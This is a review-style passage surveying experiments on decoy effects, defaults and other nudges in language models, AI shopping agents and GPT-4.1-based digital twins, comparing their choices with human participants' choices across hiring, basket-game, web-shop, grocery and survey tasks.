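Warning the model about the decoy effect did not reliably remove it. Valkanova and Yordanov added a long warning to the prompt. It defined decoys and phantom decoys and worked through an example with two interpreters and an inferior third. It also advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and to ignore anyone who was worse than another candidate on every relevant qualification or who couldn't be hired. Averaged over the six jobs, the warning made no significant difference to either model.

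Within this average, GPT-4 showed some large changes for individual jobs. The warning reduced and even reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, and slightly increased it for other jobs. With only six jobs, the test could easily miss a moderate benefit. But an employer who added the warning could not know in advance whether it would help, do nothing or turn the bias against the target. Four descriptions of the recruiter's role, from "You are an expert recruiter" to a paragraph about fairness and precision, made no significant difference either.

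A more dependable remedy is to have the model score each option without showing it the others, so that a decoy can't affect the scores of the others. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured what is lost by doing this. They tested jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories, such as a bank customer's possible reasons for writing, and returns a probability for each. They took the right category and the strongest wrong one, added a third, and checked whether the odds between the original two stayed the same, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires.

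Every kind of added category shifted the odds. Even an unrelated news topic shifted them by more than the model's ordinary variation between identical requests, although the topic received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. When Rajput and colleagues instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each category, the shifts almost disappeared, but the model picked the right category 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing the options evidently gives the model useful information. It is unknown whether a shopping or hiring assistant would lose a similar amount of accuracy without that comparison.

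The shifts in this classifier were a similarity effect. Adding a category similar to the wrong answer lowered the wrong answer's probability and improved the odds of the right one by about 10 percent, which would move an even split to roughly 52.5 against 47.5. An attraction effect would have moved the odds the other way. However, a category that resembles another is not worse in every respect, as a more expensive and less tasty beer is. The result is therefore solid evidence that a 2026 model's probabilities depend on the list of options, but only weak evidence about true decoys.

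### Few tests on newer models

Few published experiments have tested general-purpose models released in 2025 or 2026 on menus with and without a decoy. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) tested four models available in 2024 on choices between phones, job candidates and other options. The attraction effect was about 4 points for GPT-4o, 13 for the larger Llama 3 model and 10 for the smaller one, but −39 for GPT-4o-mini. Telling GPT-4o to behave like a conscientious person raised its effect to 23 points, although one would expect conscientious people to be harder to sway.

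The phone menu casts doubt on these numbers. The target costs $800 or $900, and the decoy costs $600, $850 or $1,000. In half of the combinations, the decoy is cheaper than the target, and a buyer could sensibly prefer it. The template also labels the third phone as the decoy. GPT-4o-mini's strongly negative score could reflect an ordinary preference for a cheaper phone rather than a decoy effect that backfired.

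Later publications have not filled the gap. *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios* (Goel, 2026) included the decoy effect among five biases but again tested GPT-4o-mini. Cherep and colleagues gave sets of three products to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models from 2025, but they measured the influence of price, rating and position, not the effect of adding an inferior product.

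Recent work still uses the older results to support claims about current systems. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which sellers exploit the weaknesses of AI shoppers, including their susceptibility to decoys. It relies on the 2023 experiment by Itzhak and colleagues for the decoy effect in models, although the scores in that experiment range from clearly positive to clearly negative. It also puts the human effect at 20 to 30 percent, well above the 9 points that Huber and colleagues measured.

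A newer model could plausibly show the decoy effect or not. Valkanova and Yordanov required a one-letter answer, and a model that reasons at length before answering might notice that one candidate is worse than another and ignore the worse one. But the effect was larger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, both on average in the hiring experiment and in the product choices where the better-rated option was the target. Greater capability did not remove the effect in those models, so it would be unwise to assume that it has in newer ones.

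### The missing human comparison

An experiment on medical search results asked both people and models to rate the credibility of medical information. The decoy was a second, more conspicuous piece of misinformation shown alongside the first. Larger and more recent models were generally better at distinguishing credible information from misinformation, but they tended to rate a piece of misinformation as more credible when the decoy accompanied it. People showed the effect too, though across fewer topics and conditions than the models.

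This is closer to a fair comparison than anything in the product and hiring experiments, and it suggests that models can be more susceptible than people. However, it measures ratings, not choices. A dubious claim can look better beside an absurd one without anyone being willing to act on it, and higher ratings do not violate regularity, which is a rule about shares of choices. An effect that appears in more conditions is also not necessarily larger in each of them. The result is still worrying because the task has right answers, so any rise in the credibility of misinformation is an error.

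Neither Itzhak and colleagues nor Valkanova and Yordanov gave their menus to human participants. Itzhak and colleagues say that a positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as the human bias, but the score doesn't show whether the two are similar in size. GPT-4's +38 might be four times the effect that the same phones, cars and frying pans would have on people, or about the same, and only testing people on those menus would show which.

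Leakage adds to the uncertainty. A price paired with a quality rating is the format of the 1982 experiment and of many later descriptions of it, and the hiring prompts keep the same structure of two options with opposite strengths and an inferior third. A model could have learned from such texts to pick the target, or to recognise the trick and avoid it, so leakage could make the effect look larger or smaller than it would be with unfamiliar options. The digital twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* answered newly written decoy questions and showed no attraction effect. The new questions could explain this, but so could the fact that the twins were answering as particular people instead of choosing for themselves.

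## Nudges given to models that choose: a game with known human results, and web shops

In some nudge experiments, people and models faced the same choices, which is an advantage over the decoy experiments. The closest comparison uses a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023) created for human players in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents*. Cherep and colleagues gave the game to eight language models in 2025 and added six newer models in the final version of their paper, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026).

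### The basket game

Each round shows a table with a column for every basket and a row for every kind of prize. The player can see what each prize is worth, but not how many of each prize a basket holds. Revealing one of these numbers usually costs 2 points. After choosing a basket, the player earns

net earnings = (value of prize A × number of A prizes) + (value of prize B × number of B prizes) + … − cost of reveals

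The prize values always add up to 30 points, and a basket holds 0 to 10 of each prize, with an average of 5. A player who picks a basket at random and reveals nothing therefore earns 30 × 5 = 150 points on average. The best possible strategy earns about 184.

One round in the instructions has five baskets, with prize A worth 23 points and prize B worth 7. The player spends 6 points to learn that basket 2 has 4 A prizes, basket 4 has 5 A prizes and basket 3 has 3 B prizes. The best guess for every hidden number is 5, so the expected values are 127 points for basket 2 (4 × 23 + 5 × 7), 136 for basket 3 and 150 for basket 4. The player takes basket 4, which has 4 B prizes and is worth 143 points (5 × 23 + 4 × 7), or 137 after subtracting the 6 points spent. That is less than the average for a random pick, so spending points on information can leave a player worse off.

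People played for small amounts of real money. Every 30 points were worth one cent, so each reveal cost them less than a tenth of a cent. The models got the same instructions, quiz and practice rounds as text, and called functions to reveal a number or choose a basket.

### Defaults, suggestions and highlighting

The default in this game is the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what they are worth. Players are offered this basket before they have revealed anything, and those who decline can still choose it later. Half of the rounds have no offer, which shows how often players choose that basket without one.

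The game suggests a random basket and reveals that basket's highest number without deducting points, with a line such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" A late suggestion is a sixth basket that appears only after the player has provisionally picked one of five. The highlighted row, where each reveal deducts 1 point instead of 3, is also random.

The table gives the results from the 2025 version.

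| Measure | People | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket chosen when there is no offer | 51% | close to people for most, 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Default basket chosen when there is an offer | 88% | 99–100% for five, 94% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 89–91% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Early suggestion taken | 37% | 62–99% |
| Late suggestion taken | 34% | 13% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 15% for o3-mini, higher than people for the other six |
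| First reveal in the highlighted row | 81% | 88–98% for three, lower than people for most |

The final version reports that people took 35 percent of early suggestions and 25 percent of late ones. Both versions use the same human data but different statistical analyses, which presumably explains the change. A model that took 30 percent of late suggestions would be more sensitive than people by the final version's figures and less sensitive by the earlier version's.

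The title of the 2025 version calls the models hypersensitive, and the results for early suggestions support this description best. All eight models followed these suggestions more often than people did, which could lower their scores. GPT-4o earned 171 points per round without suggestions, the same as people. With early suggestions it earned at most 159, while people still earned 172.

The description fits less well for highlighting, where most of the models responded less than people did on the overall measure. Unlike the models, people took into account whether the highlighted row held the most valuable prize. According to the final version, they started in that row 94 percent of the time when it did and 57 percent of the time when it did not. Most models started there 83 to 100 percent of the time even when the row held a less valuable prize, while Claude 3 Haiku hardly ever started there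 even when it held the most valuable one. Starting with a less valuable prize can make sense, though, for example when it is worth 13 points rather than 16 but its numbers cost a third as much to reveal.

Late suggestions are also hard to judge, because by then the player may already have found a good basket. Cherep and colleagues treat a sharp drop between early and late acceptance as a sign that timing alone steers the model, since timing doesn't change what the suggested basket is worth. But someone who has found the best of five baskets should switch to a random sixth only if it is better, which happens one time in six, or about 17 percent of the time. Players who know less about their five baskets should switch more often. o3-mini accepts 15 percent of late suggestions, which is well below the human rate but not clearly wrong.

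Gemini 1.5 Pro's near-human rate for defaults is misleading in a different way, because the model reached its choices differently from people. Without human examples in its prompt, it always declined the default, played on, and then usually chose the same basket.

### When following a nudge pays

The default in the basket game is informative. Suppose one basket has 3 A prizes and 9 B prizes, and another has 6 A prizes and 4 B prizes. The first is the default because it has more prizes. If both prizes are worth 15 points, the default is worth 180 points and the other basket 150. If A is worth 23 and B is worth 7, the default is worth 132 and the other basket 166. The default is a good choice when prizes have similar values but can be a poor one when they don't. Players learn from the offer how the default is chosen, and they can see the prize values before they decide.

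Following the default worked well in practice. People earned 161 points per round without the default and 175 with it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku each earned 179.5 with it. Their scores are identical because all four accepted the default every time and got the same baskets. The difference of about 5 points between these models and people was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think that people's greater caution helped them. The best possible strategy would have added only another 4 points.

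Cherep and colleagues object that high earnings can hide indiscriminate compliance, as with Claude 3 Haiku. It accepted every default, which was profitable, but also 99 percent of early suggestions, which were for random baskets. Such a model will do well only where whoever sets the default has the player's interests in mind. People were not very discriminating about defaults either, and accepted the best basket about as often as inferior ones.

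Suggestions contain some information too, even though the basket is chosen at random. If A is worth 19 points and B is worth 11, a basket with 8 A prizes is worth 152 points before counting any B prizes, and probably about 200 in total, so taking it immediately is reasonable. If the free number is for a prize worth only 3 points, it reveals very little about the basket's total. It is therefore impossible to tell from the acceptance rate alone whether a model is using good judgment or just complying. GPT-4o's fall in earnings is better evidence of a problem than its 64 percent acceptance rate.

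The fourth kind of nudge tests whether players can use better information. The game reveals six numbers for free at the start of a round. Three are always random. The other three are random, extreme (as far as possible from 5), or "optimal", meaning that Callaway and colleagues selected them with a mathematical model of how people search when looking and thinking have a cost. People earned 163 points with random numbers, 170 with extreme ones and 175 with optimal ones. GPT-5 earned 172, 177 and 180, and most of the other models also improved. GPT-4o mini earned between 130 and 138 with all three kinds, which is worse than choosing at random. Sensitivity to how a choice is presented can therefore be useful.

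### Examples, reasoning and their cost

Cherep and colleagues tried to make the models play more like people by asking them to reason step by step and, separately, by putting 12 rounds played by people into the prompt. The human examples changed how some models searched. GPT-4o mini had often paid to reveal whole rows or columns, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had usually chosen without revealing anything. With human examples, GPT-4o's number of reveals in the suggestion game became statistically indistinguishable from people's. But neither method removed the gap between models and people in how strongly they responded to nudges.

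Training a model to reason at length before it answers worked better, at least for the strongest models. In the final version, o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people in how often they took defaults and suggestions. Smaller reasoning models were less human-like. GPT-5 Mini took the default 99 percent of the time, and o3-mini took it every time.

The amount of reasoning also affected how a single model responded to nudges. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99 percent of defaults. More reasoning lowered this rate, and with a medium amount, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted the default less often than people. With a low amount of reasoning, GPT-5 took early suggestions more often than people did (60 percent against 35 percent) and late ones less often (13 percent against 25 percent). Extra reasoning had no consistent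 benefit for highlighting, as it made GPT-5 less likely to start in an inferior row but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to.

Reasoning is also expensive. In rounds with a default, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning for GPT-5, and medium reasoning cost more than 100 times as much. The extra reasoning had little benefit in these rounds, because almost every model earned 175 to 179 points, including those that accepted the default automatically. It was more worthwhile in rounds with a suggestion, where only the four strongest reasoning models matched people's earnings.

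### Labels in a web shop

The basket game makes the value of a nudge easy to calculate, but few real decisions look like it. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep and colleagues tested agents in a simulated web shop. Their software, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent reads it. The agent has two product pages open and must put one of the products in the cart. In some trials, ABxLab adds a line to one page describing the product as a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. Other lines mention limited stock, free shipping, a second item free, or a drawback such as a ban on returns.

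In this experiment, 30 people also made 50 choices each between the same pairs of products. An added line shifted their choices by 9.9 percentage points on average, with the sign reversed for lines about drawbacks. The table shows this effect for some of the 17 models. In the first column, the products kept their original prices and ratings. In the second, the researchers gave both products in a pair the same price and rating.

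| Chooser | Original prices and ratings | Equal prices and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −4.0 | 11.8 |

When the added lines were tested with the original prices and ratings, the only version people saw, eight of the 17 models responded more than people and nine responded less. Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that the models are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured is therefore too strong for the added lines. The significance level of the human figure also implies a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points in either direction, so several models cannot be clearly distinguished from people.

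The models differed from people more consistently in their reaction to ratings. A higher rating raised o3's chance of choosing a product by 78 points, compared with 5 points for people. This helps to explain the second column, because o3 mostly went by ratings when ratings and prices differed, and a best-seller label had little effect. When ratings and prices were equal, the label was one of the few remaining differences. People might also rely on a label more in that case, but nobody asked them to choose between equal products.

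Not all of these responses are biases. The offer of a second item free had the second-largest effect on the models, after the Wirecutter recommendation. It halves the price per item, so a shopper who ignored it would often be making a mistake.

### Position, badges and new versions

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents pick one product from a screenshot of a simulated shop, which showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomised each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and randomly added labels such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a notice that only a few were left. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in eight product categories.

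They estimated a coefficient β for each feature with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. Adding a feature multiplies the odds of choosing a product by e^β. The coefficient of the "Overall Pick" label was 1.06 for Claude Sonnet 4, so the label multiplies the odds by about 2.9. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of choosing a product, the odds are 1 to 9, and the label raises them to 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24 percent. The table applies the same calculation to all three labels.

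| Label added to a product with a 10% share | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Pick | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Sponsored | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Only a few left | 9% | 9% | 7% |

The effect of the low-stock notice was statistically significant only for Gemini. The "Sponsored" label makes a product less likely to be chosen if its position stays the same. But a seller who buys an advertisement usually also gets a better position, which can help the product far more than the label hurts it.

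Position had a large effect, but the best spot depended on the model. With eight equally attractive products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time. That product's share would rise to about 27 percent in the second column of the top row, but only to about 11 percent in the top left corner. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third and fourth. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Neither did replacing the screenshot with a plain list of product data, so the effect does not come from how the models process images.

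These preferences can change when a model is updated. While Allouah and colleagues were working on the experiment, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, and the release clearly favoured the top one. Although the products were the same, the best-seller changed in several categories, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

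*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) examines defaults in decisions where individual and group interests can conflict. It concludes that a model's susceptibility to a default varies with the prompt and the software around the model, so it is not a stable property of the model. A seller or regulator who wants to know how "AI shoppers" respond to a label therefore needs to test specific versions with specific prompts, and test again after updates.

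### Reasoning in a grocery store

The most recent web-shop experiment adds evidence on reasoning. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser through its graphical user interface (GUI), by reading pages, clicking and typing. The researchers ran 3,600 agents using six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning either off or set to high. Each agent bought six groceries for a dinner with friends, choosing between two products each time.

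In one version of the store, one product in each pair was already selected. In another, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers alternated which product the nudge favoured, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the favoured product 50 percent of the time, whatever its preferences.

| Version of the store | Favoured product chosen, no reasoning | Favoured product chosen, high reasoning |
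|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues interpret this as a change in what influences the agents. Reasoning made them less susceptible to an automatic nudge but more susceptible to one that works through reflection, so it did not make them more robust overall. A simpler and more favourable interpretation is that reasoning helped the agents weigh evidence. High customer satisfaction is a reason to buy a product, while preselection is at best weak evidence of quality. On average, reasoning led these agents to rely more on satisfaction and less on preselection, as more careful thinking should.

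The averages combine models that responded quite differently. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 percent of the time, down from 84 percent, so the default no longer had any visible effect on it. Larger models account for most of the drop in default-following, while smaller ones account for most of the increase in following the satisfaction label. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, rose from 91 to 99 percent on the label. Some of the larger models already followed it almost every time without reasoning, so they had little room to increase. Halimeh and colleagues did not predict this split by size, so it needs confirmation.

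Together with the basket game, this is fairly good evidence that reasoning weakens the effect of defaults on large models. It doesn't show that reasoning protects agents from nudges in general, and a default is still very effective if models keep it 86 percent of the time after reasoning.

### The missing human groups

Few of these experiments tested people on the same task. The basket game has matching human data from the original experiment, and the ABxLab study recruited 30 people. Halimeh and colleagues adapted their store from an experiment with human shoppers (Ingendahl and colleagues, 2021). They report that the agents responded more strongly than those shoppers, but they did not recruit people for the new version, which was translated from German. Allouah and colleagues had no human group because they wanted to establish a way of measuring agents first. They note that people respond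 to position and platform endorsements in the same direction as agents do.

A human comparison group matters to anyone deciding whether to delegate a purchase to an agent, because otherwise they would usually make it themselves. Reviewers of *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) noted that agents' failures would be less concerning if people fell for the same dark patterns about as often. Dark patterns are web designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as taking out an unwanted subscription. The researchers agreed that a comparison would help, but replied that it would require a representative sample and a study that misled participants without making them unusually suspicious.

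*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also compared people and agents, using the same websites and tasks for both, with 16 manipulative designs. *DECEPTICON* (2025) reports that such designs succeeded in 31 to 33 percent of tasks with people and more than 70 percent with agents. They worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more, the reverse of what happened with defaults in the basket game. These figures show that a user could be considerably worse off with an agent than without one. They do not show how agents respond to a best-seller label, because manipulative designs go well beyond ordinary nudges.

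### Should an agent match people?

People's behavior is a useful baseline for deciding whether to delegate to an agent, but a poor target for training the agent. In the basket game, people took about a third of the early suggestions and accepted good and bad defaults equally often. There is no reason to train an agent to do the same if it can earn more for its user by playing differently. It is better to test whether the agent responds to a cue in proportion to what the cue reveals about the options.

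Buecheler and colleagues offer a way to examine this without a human group. They show a model two comparable products at the same price and add a sentence to one of them. They then raise that product's price until the model recommends it only half the time. The price difference at that point measures how much the sentence is worth to the model. The results for GPT-4o and headphones include some reasonable responses and some that are hard to defend:

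| Added sentence | Chosen at equal prices | Price premium it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few are left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| A best seller with over 10,000 buyers | 100% | 12.9% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other product's card says that 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

Choices between equal products can exaggerate a nudge's importance. In the first row, the product with the low-stock notice was chosen in almost every tie, but the notice was worth about $2 on a $130 pair of headphones. The large effects that ABxLab found with equal prices and ratings may overstate the importance of nudges for the same reason.

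The last row shows a clear error. Both sentences give the same return rate, yet GPT-4o would recommend paying about $29 more on a $130 purchase because of the wording. That would not be in a user's interest even if people made the same mistake. GPT-4o did better with expert recommendations. A recommendation from audio experts offset a price premium of about 20 percent for headphones but less than 2 percent for a coffee machine, where their opinion is irrelevant. These results come from only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, and other models had different weaknesses. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was unaffected by the wording of the return rate.

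The right response to many nudges depends on who designed them. The default in the basket game follows a published rule, and nobody profits if the player accepts it. In a real shop, the seller may preselect whatever has the highest profit margin. A platform's endorsement might summarise sales and returns that the agent cannot see, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. Allouah and colleagues' agents could not have known that the "Overall Pick" label was assigned at random, but the size of their response is difficult to justify. The researchers estimate that the label offset a 65 percent higher price for GPT-4.1 and a 138 percent higher price for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

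A response that is reasonable for one shopper can also cause trouble when millions use the same model. People differ in how much they trust a best-seller label, but copies of a model are likely to react to it much more uniformly, which gives sellers a stronger incentive to target those reactions. Cherep and colleagues argue that rules designed to protect human shoppers may therefore underestimate the risks of delegating purchases to a model. Filtering out the cues is not a complete solution. In an interview with Dolan (2026), *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, Cherep says that "nudges will always exist", although developers may be able to detect and remove deliberate attacks.

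Users can change an agent's behavior by describing what they want, but the results are crude. In ABxLab, telling six models that the user distrusts expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of those recommendations. Telling them that the user highly values such recommendations made the models follow them nearly every time, with little regard for price or ratings. A person who says they value expert advice probably still cares about price, so an agent would serve them better by neither copying the average shopper nor taking the instruction literally.

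## The same decoys and defaults given to people and to their digital twins

Most of the experiments on models' choices had no matching group of people. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 experiments at Columbia University that gave the same questions to people and to digital twins, which are simulated versions of the same people. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* is a later version of the paper. The study had 1,784 participants, according to *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a Scimex news release about its publication in *Science Advances*.

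### Building a twin from 500 answers

The participants had already answered 500 questions for an earlier dataset. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the paper describing that dataset, reports that this took them about 2.4 hours on average, over four rounds. Of the questions, 279 came from personality tests, 85 measured cognitive ability, and 48 came from experiments on biases and mental shortcuts. Another 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price, 34 measured economic preferences such as attitudes to risk, and 14 covered demographics.

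Peng and colleagues built each twin from these answers by prompting GPT-4.1, without training a model. They put all of a person's questions and answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt and asked the model to complete a new survey as that person. They also instructed it to stay consistent with the earlier answers and to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". Each twin received the same version of the survey as its human counterpart, so if a person saw a menu with a decoy, the twin did too.

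With this design, researchers can check whether a twin gives its counterpart's answer and, separately, whether twins as a group shift their answers as people do. Across all 164 outcomes in the 19 experiments, the twins' answers were 75 percent accurate. This score is 100 percent minus the average distance between a twin's answer and its counterpart's, as a percentage of the scale. Random answers would have scored 63 percent, and people who answered other questions twice scored 82 percent against themselves. Like other measures of statistical realism, this score does not show whether the twins react to a decoy or a default.

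Previous tests of digital twins mostly used published surveys and experiments, so leakage of the results into the training data could explain a success. Even so, in one such test, twins built from the same dataset reproduced only about half of the effects. The 19 experiments included both new and published material, which allows a rough comparison of the two.

### Decoys for printers, televisions and phone plans

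In the decoy experiment, 501 people and their twins each made three hypothetical purchases after a practice round. One menu had two products, another added a decoy, and a third instead added an extreme option that made one of the original products the middle choice. The order of the menus varied, and each menu offered printers, televisions or phone plans at random. Peng and colleagues wrote all the product descriptions for the experiment.

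The analysis estimates a coefficient, β, for the decoy's effect on the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of choosing the target. The menu with the decoy is coded +1 and the pair without it −1, so the log-odds differ by 2β between them. For people, β was 0.18, so the decoy raised the log-odds by 0.36 and multiplied the odds by e^0.36, or about 1.4. Someone with a 50 percent chance of choosing the target from the pair would have a 59 percent chance with the decoy present. This 9-point increase matches the average that Huber and colleagues found in 1982, though the margin of error runs from about 2 to 15 points.

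The twins' β was −0.24, so they showed no sign of an attraction effect. On every menu, they also chose the target far more often than people did, with log-odds about 2.8 higher on average. The table shows what these coefficients imply if a typical person chooses the target from the pair half the time. The percentages are illustrative, not the shares observed in the experiment.

| Option added to the pair | β for people | β for twins | Target's share, people | Target's share, twins |
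|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.18 (p = .01) | −0.24 (p = .10) | 50% → 59% | 96% → 94% |
| Extreme option | 0.06 (p = .38) | −0.54 (p < .001) | 50% → 53% | 97% → 92% |

A ceiling could hide an attraction effect in the twins. If 96 percent of them already choose the target, an increase in log-odds as large as people's would raise the share only to about 97 percent. Measuring in log-odds partly corrects for this, and the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the twins' β is still only about 0.03, well below people's 0.18. However, log-odds are very sensitive near the ceiling, where a few stray choices of the third option can outweigh a real gain from the competitor.

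The twins favoured the target even when choosing from a pair with no decoy. Nothing in such a pair marks one product as the target, so the target must usually have been the same product for everyone. The experiment therefore tested whether a decoy could push twins further toward a product they nearly always chose anyway. A decoy for the other product would have been a better test, because almost all of the twins could have switched to it.

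The experiment is therefore weak evidence that twins resist decoys in general, but much stronger evidence against using these twins to forecast sales. A shop relying on them would have wrongly expected nearly all customers to want one product and a decoy to bring no benefit.

Peng and colleagues report that neither people nor twins showed a compromise effect when an extreme option was added, and that the twins' effect was significantly negative. These results are hard to interpret because the study measured the middle option's own share, whereas Simonson's prediction was about its share relative to the other original option. Ordinary substitution would be enough to explain the fall in the middle option's share among the twins. People's choices may even contain a compromise effect in Simonson's sense, because the middle option's share did not fall noticeably, so any buyers who switched to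 the extreme option probably came mainly from the other original option. People who took longer to answer showed a significant compromise effect even by the study's stricter measure, but that analysis was exploratory.

The twins predicted individual choices better than chance. They matched their human counterparts in 58 percent of choices from the pair (50 percent by chance), 59 percent with the decoy (33 percent by chance) and 55 percent with the extreme option (33 percent by chance). But chance is a weak baseline. Few people choose a decoy, so random guessing between the other two options would be right almost half the time instead of a third. And if nearly all twins choose the target, their success rate mostly reflects how many people chose it too, so predicting the target for everyone might have worked just as well.

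### Defaults for organ donation and green energy

The default experiment gave 600 people and their twins two hypothetical decisions. One was Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 organ-donation question, word for word. The other was a choice between a cheaper and a greener electricity supplier, taken from an experiment that Pichert and Katsikopoulos published in 2008 but with new company names. In each task, half of the conditions made the socially beneficial option the default, so that people had to opt out of it, and the other half required them to opt in.

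Opt-out is coded +1 and opt-in −1, so the two conditions again differ by 2β in log-odds. For green energy, people's β was 0.50, so the green default multiplied their odds of choosing the green supplier by e^1.00, or about 2.7. The table also gives the effects in percentage points.

| Task | β for people | β for twins | Effect on people | Effect on twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green energy | 0.50 (p < .001) | 0.14 (p = .08) | about 25 points | about 7 points |
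| Organ donation | 0.09 (p = .28) | 0.92 (p < .001) | about 4 points | about 34 points |

The two human effects given in percentage points also appear in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, a reanalysis by Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026). The twins' effect of 7 percentage points was converted from β, assuming a share near 50 percent. For organ donation, 61 percent of people and 88 percent of twins were donors under opt-out. Across both conditions, 59 percent of people and 71 percent of twins were donors. If the opt-in and opt-out groups were equally large, about 57 percent of people and 54 percent of twins were donors under opt-in.

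The twins responded to the default more like the participants in Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 study than like the people they were supposed to represent. The gap between the twins' shares under the two defaults was almost as large as the 40 points found in that study, while their human counterparts hardly responded to the default. Both of the twins' shares were higher than the published ones, so they were not copies.

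It is more accurate to say that the twins underestimated the default effect for green energy than to conclude, as Peng and colleagues do, that they showed none. The twins' estimated effect (β) was positive, with a margin of error that allows for anything from no effect to about 15 points. Even 15 points is well below the 25-point effect in people.

Predicting individual choices well did not mean predicting the default effect well. For green energy, the twins missed most of the effect but matched 69 percent of individual choices, presumably because they picked up who cares about the environment or about saving money. For organ donation, they matched 58 percent, significantly better than a coin toss. But 59 percent of people were donors, so predicting that everyone would be a donor would have been slightly more accurate.

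Human judgment did better on the green-energy default. Peng and colleagues told 68 academics, managers, students and others what share of people chose the green supplier when the cheaper one was the default, then asked them to predict the share when the green supplier was the default. The 95 percent interval around the group's average prediction included people's actual response, as it did in the four other experiments. The group was worse at predicting the twins, whose effects fell outside the interval in three of the five experiments. So anyone planning to use twins cannot rely on experts to anticipate where the twins will go wrong.

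### Prompts to think about accuracy

Another of the 19 experiments tested a nudge against misinformation. Pennycook and colleagues had found in 2021 that people share fewer false political headlines, relative to true ones, after a prompt to think about accuracy. Peng and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 1,003 people and their twins, using 16 entertainment headlines, such as a false one about the discovery of pink bananas and a true one about Spotify launching playlists for dogs left home alone. One group first rated the accuracy of unrelated headlines. A second group first said whether it is important to share only accurate content. Of the two control groups, one saw no prompt and the other rated how funny a headline was.

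Participants then rated how likely they were to share each headline, from 1 to 6. The table shows the average ratings implied by the regression for the group without a prompt and the group that first rated accuracy.

| Participants | Prompt | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | none | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| People | rate accuracy | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| Twins | none | 3.14 | 3.12 |
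| Twins | rate accuracy | 2.79 | 3.39 |

The accuracy prompt widened the gap between true and false headlines by about 0.6 points among the twins. Among people, it widened the gap by only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The question about importance had a slightly smaller effect on the twins (0.44) and almost none on people (0.03). Peng and colleagues suggest that people share entertaining news because it is fun, and that a twin does not experience fun. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. A platform that tried out the prompt on these twins would have wrongly expected it to work on entertainment news, as it had on political news.

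### Too rational, or too familiar with the research?

Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for such differences. One is "hyper-rationality", meaning that twins know more and reason better than the people they represent. The other is leakage, which they use to explain why the twins showed a strong effect in a well-known experiment. The four results with a clear human comparison differ in how new the material was:

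| Experiment | Material | Who responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction decoy | new products in a familiar format | people |
| Green-energy default | published scenario with new company names | people |
| Organ-donation default | published text, word for word | twins |
| Accuracy prompts | published method with new headlines | twins |

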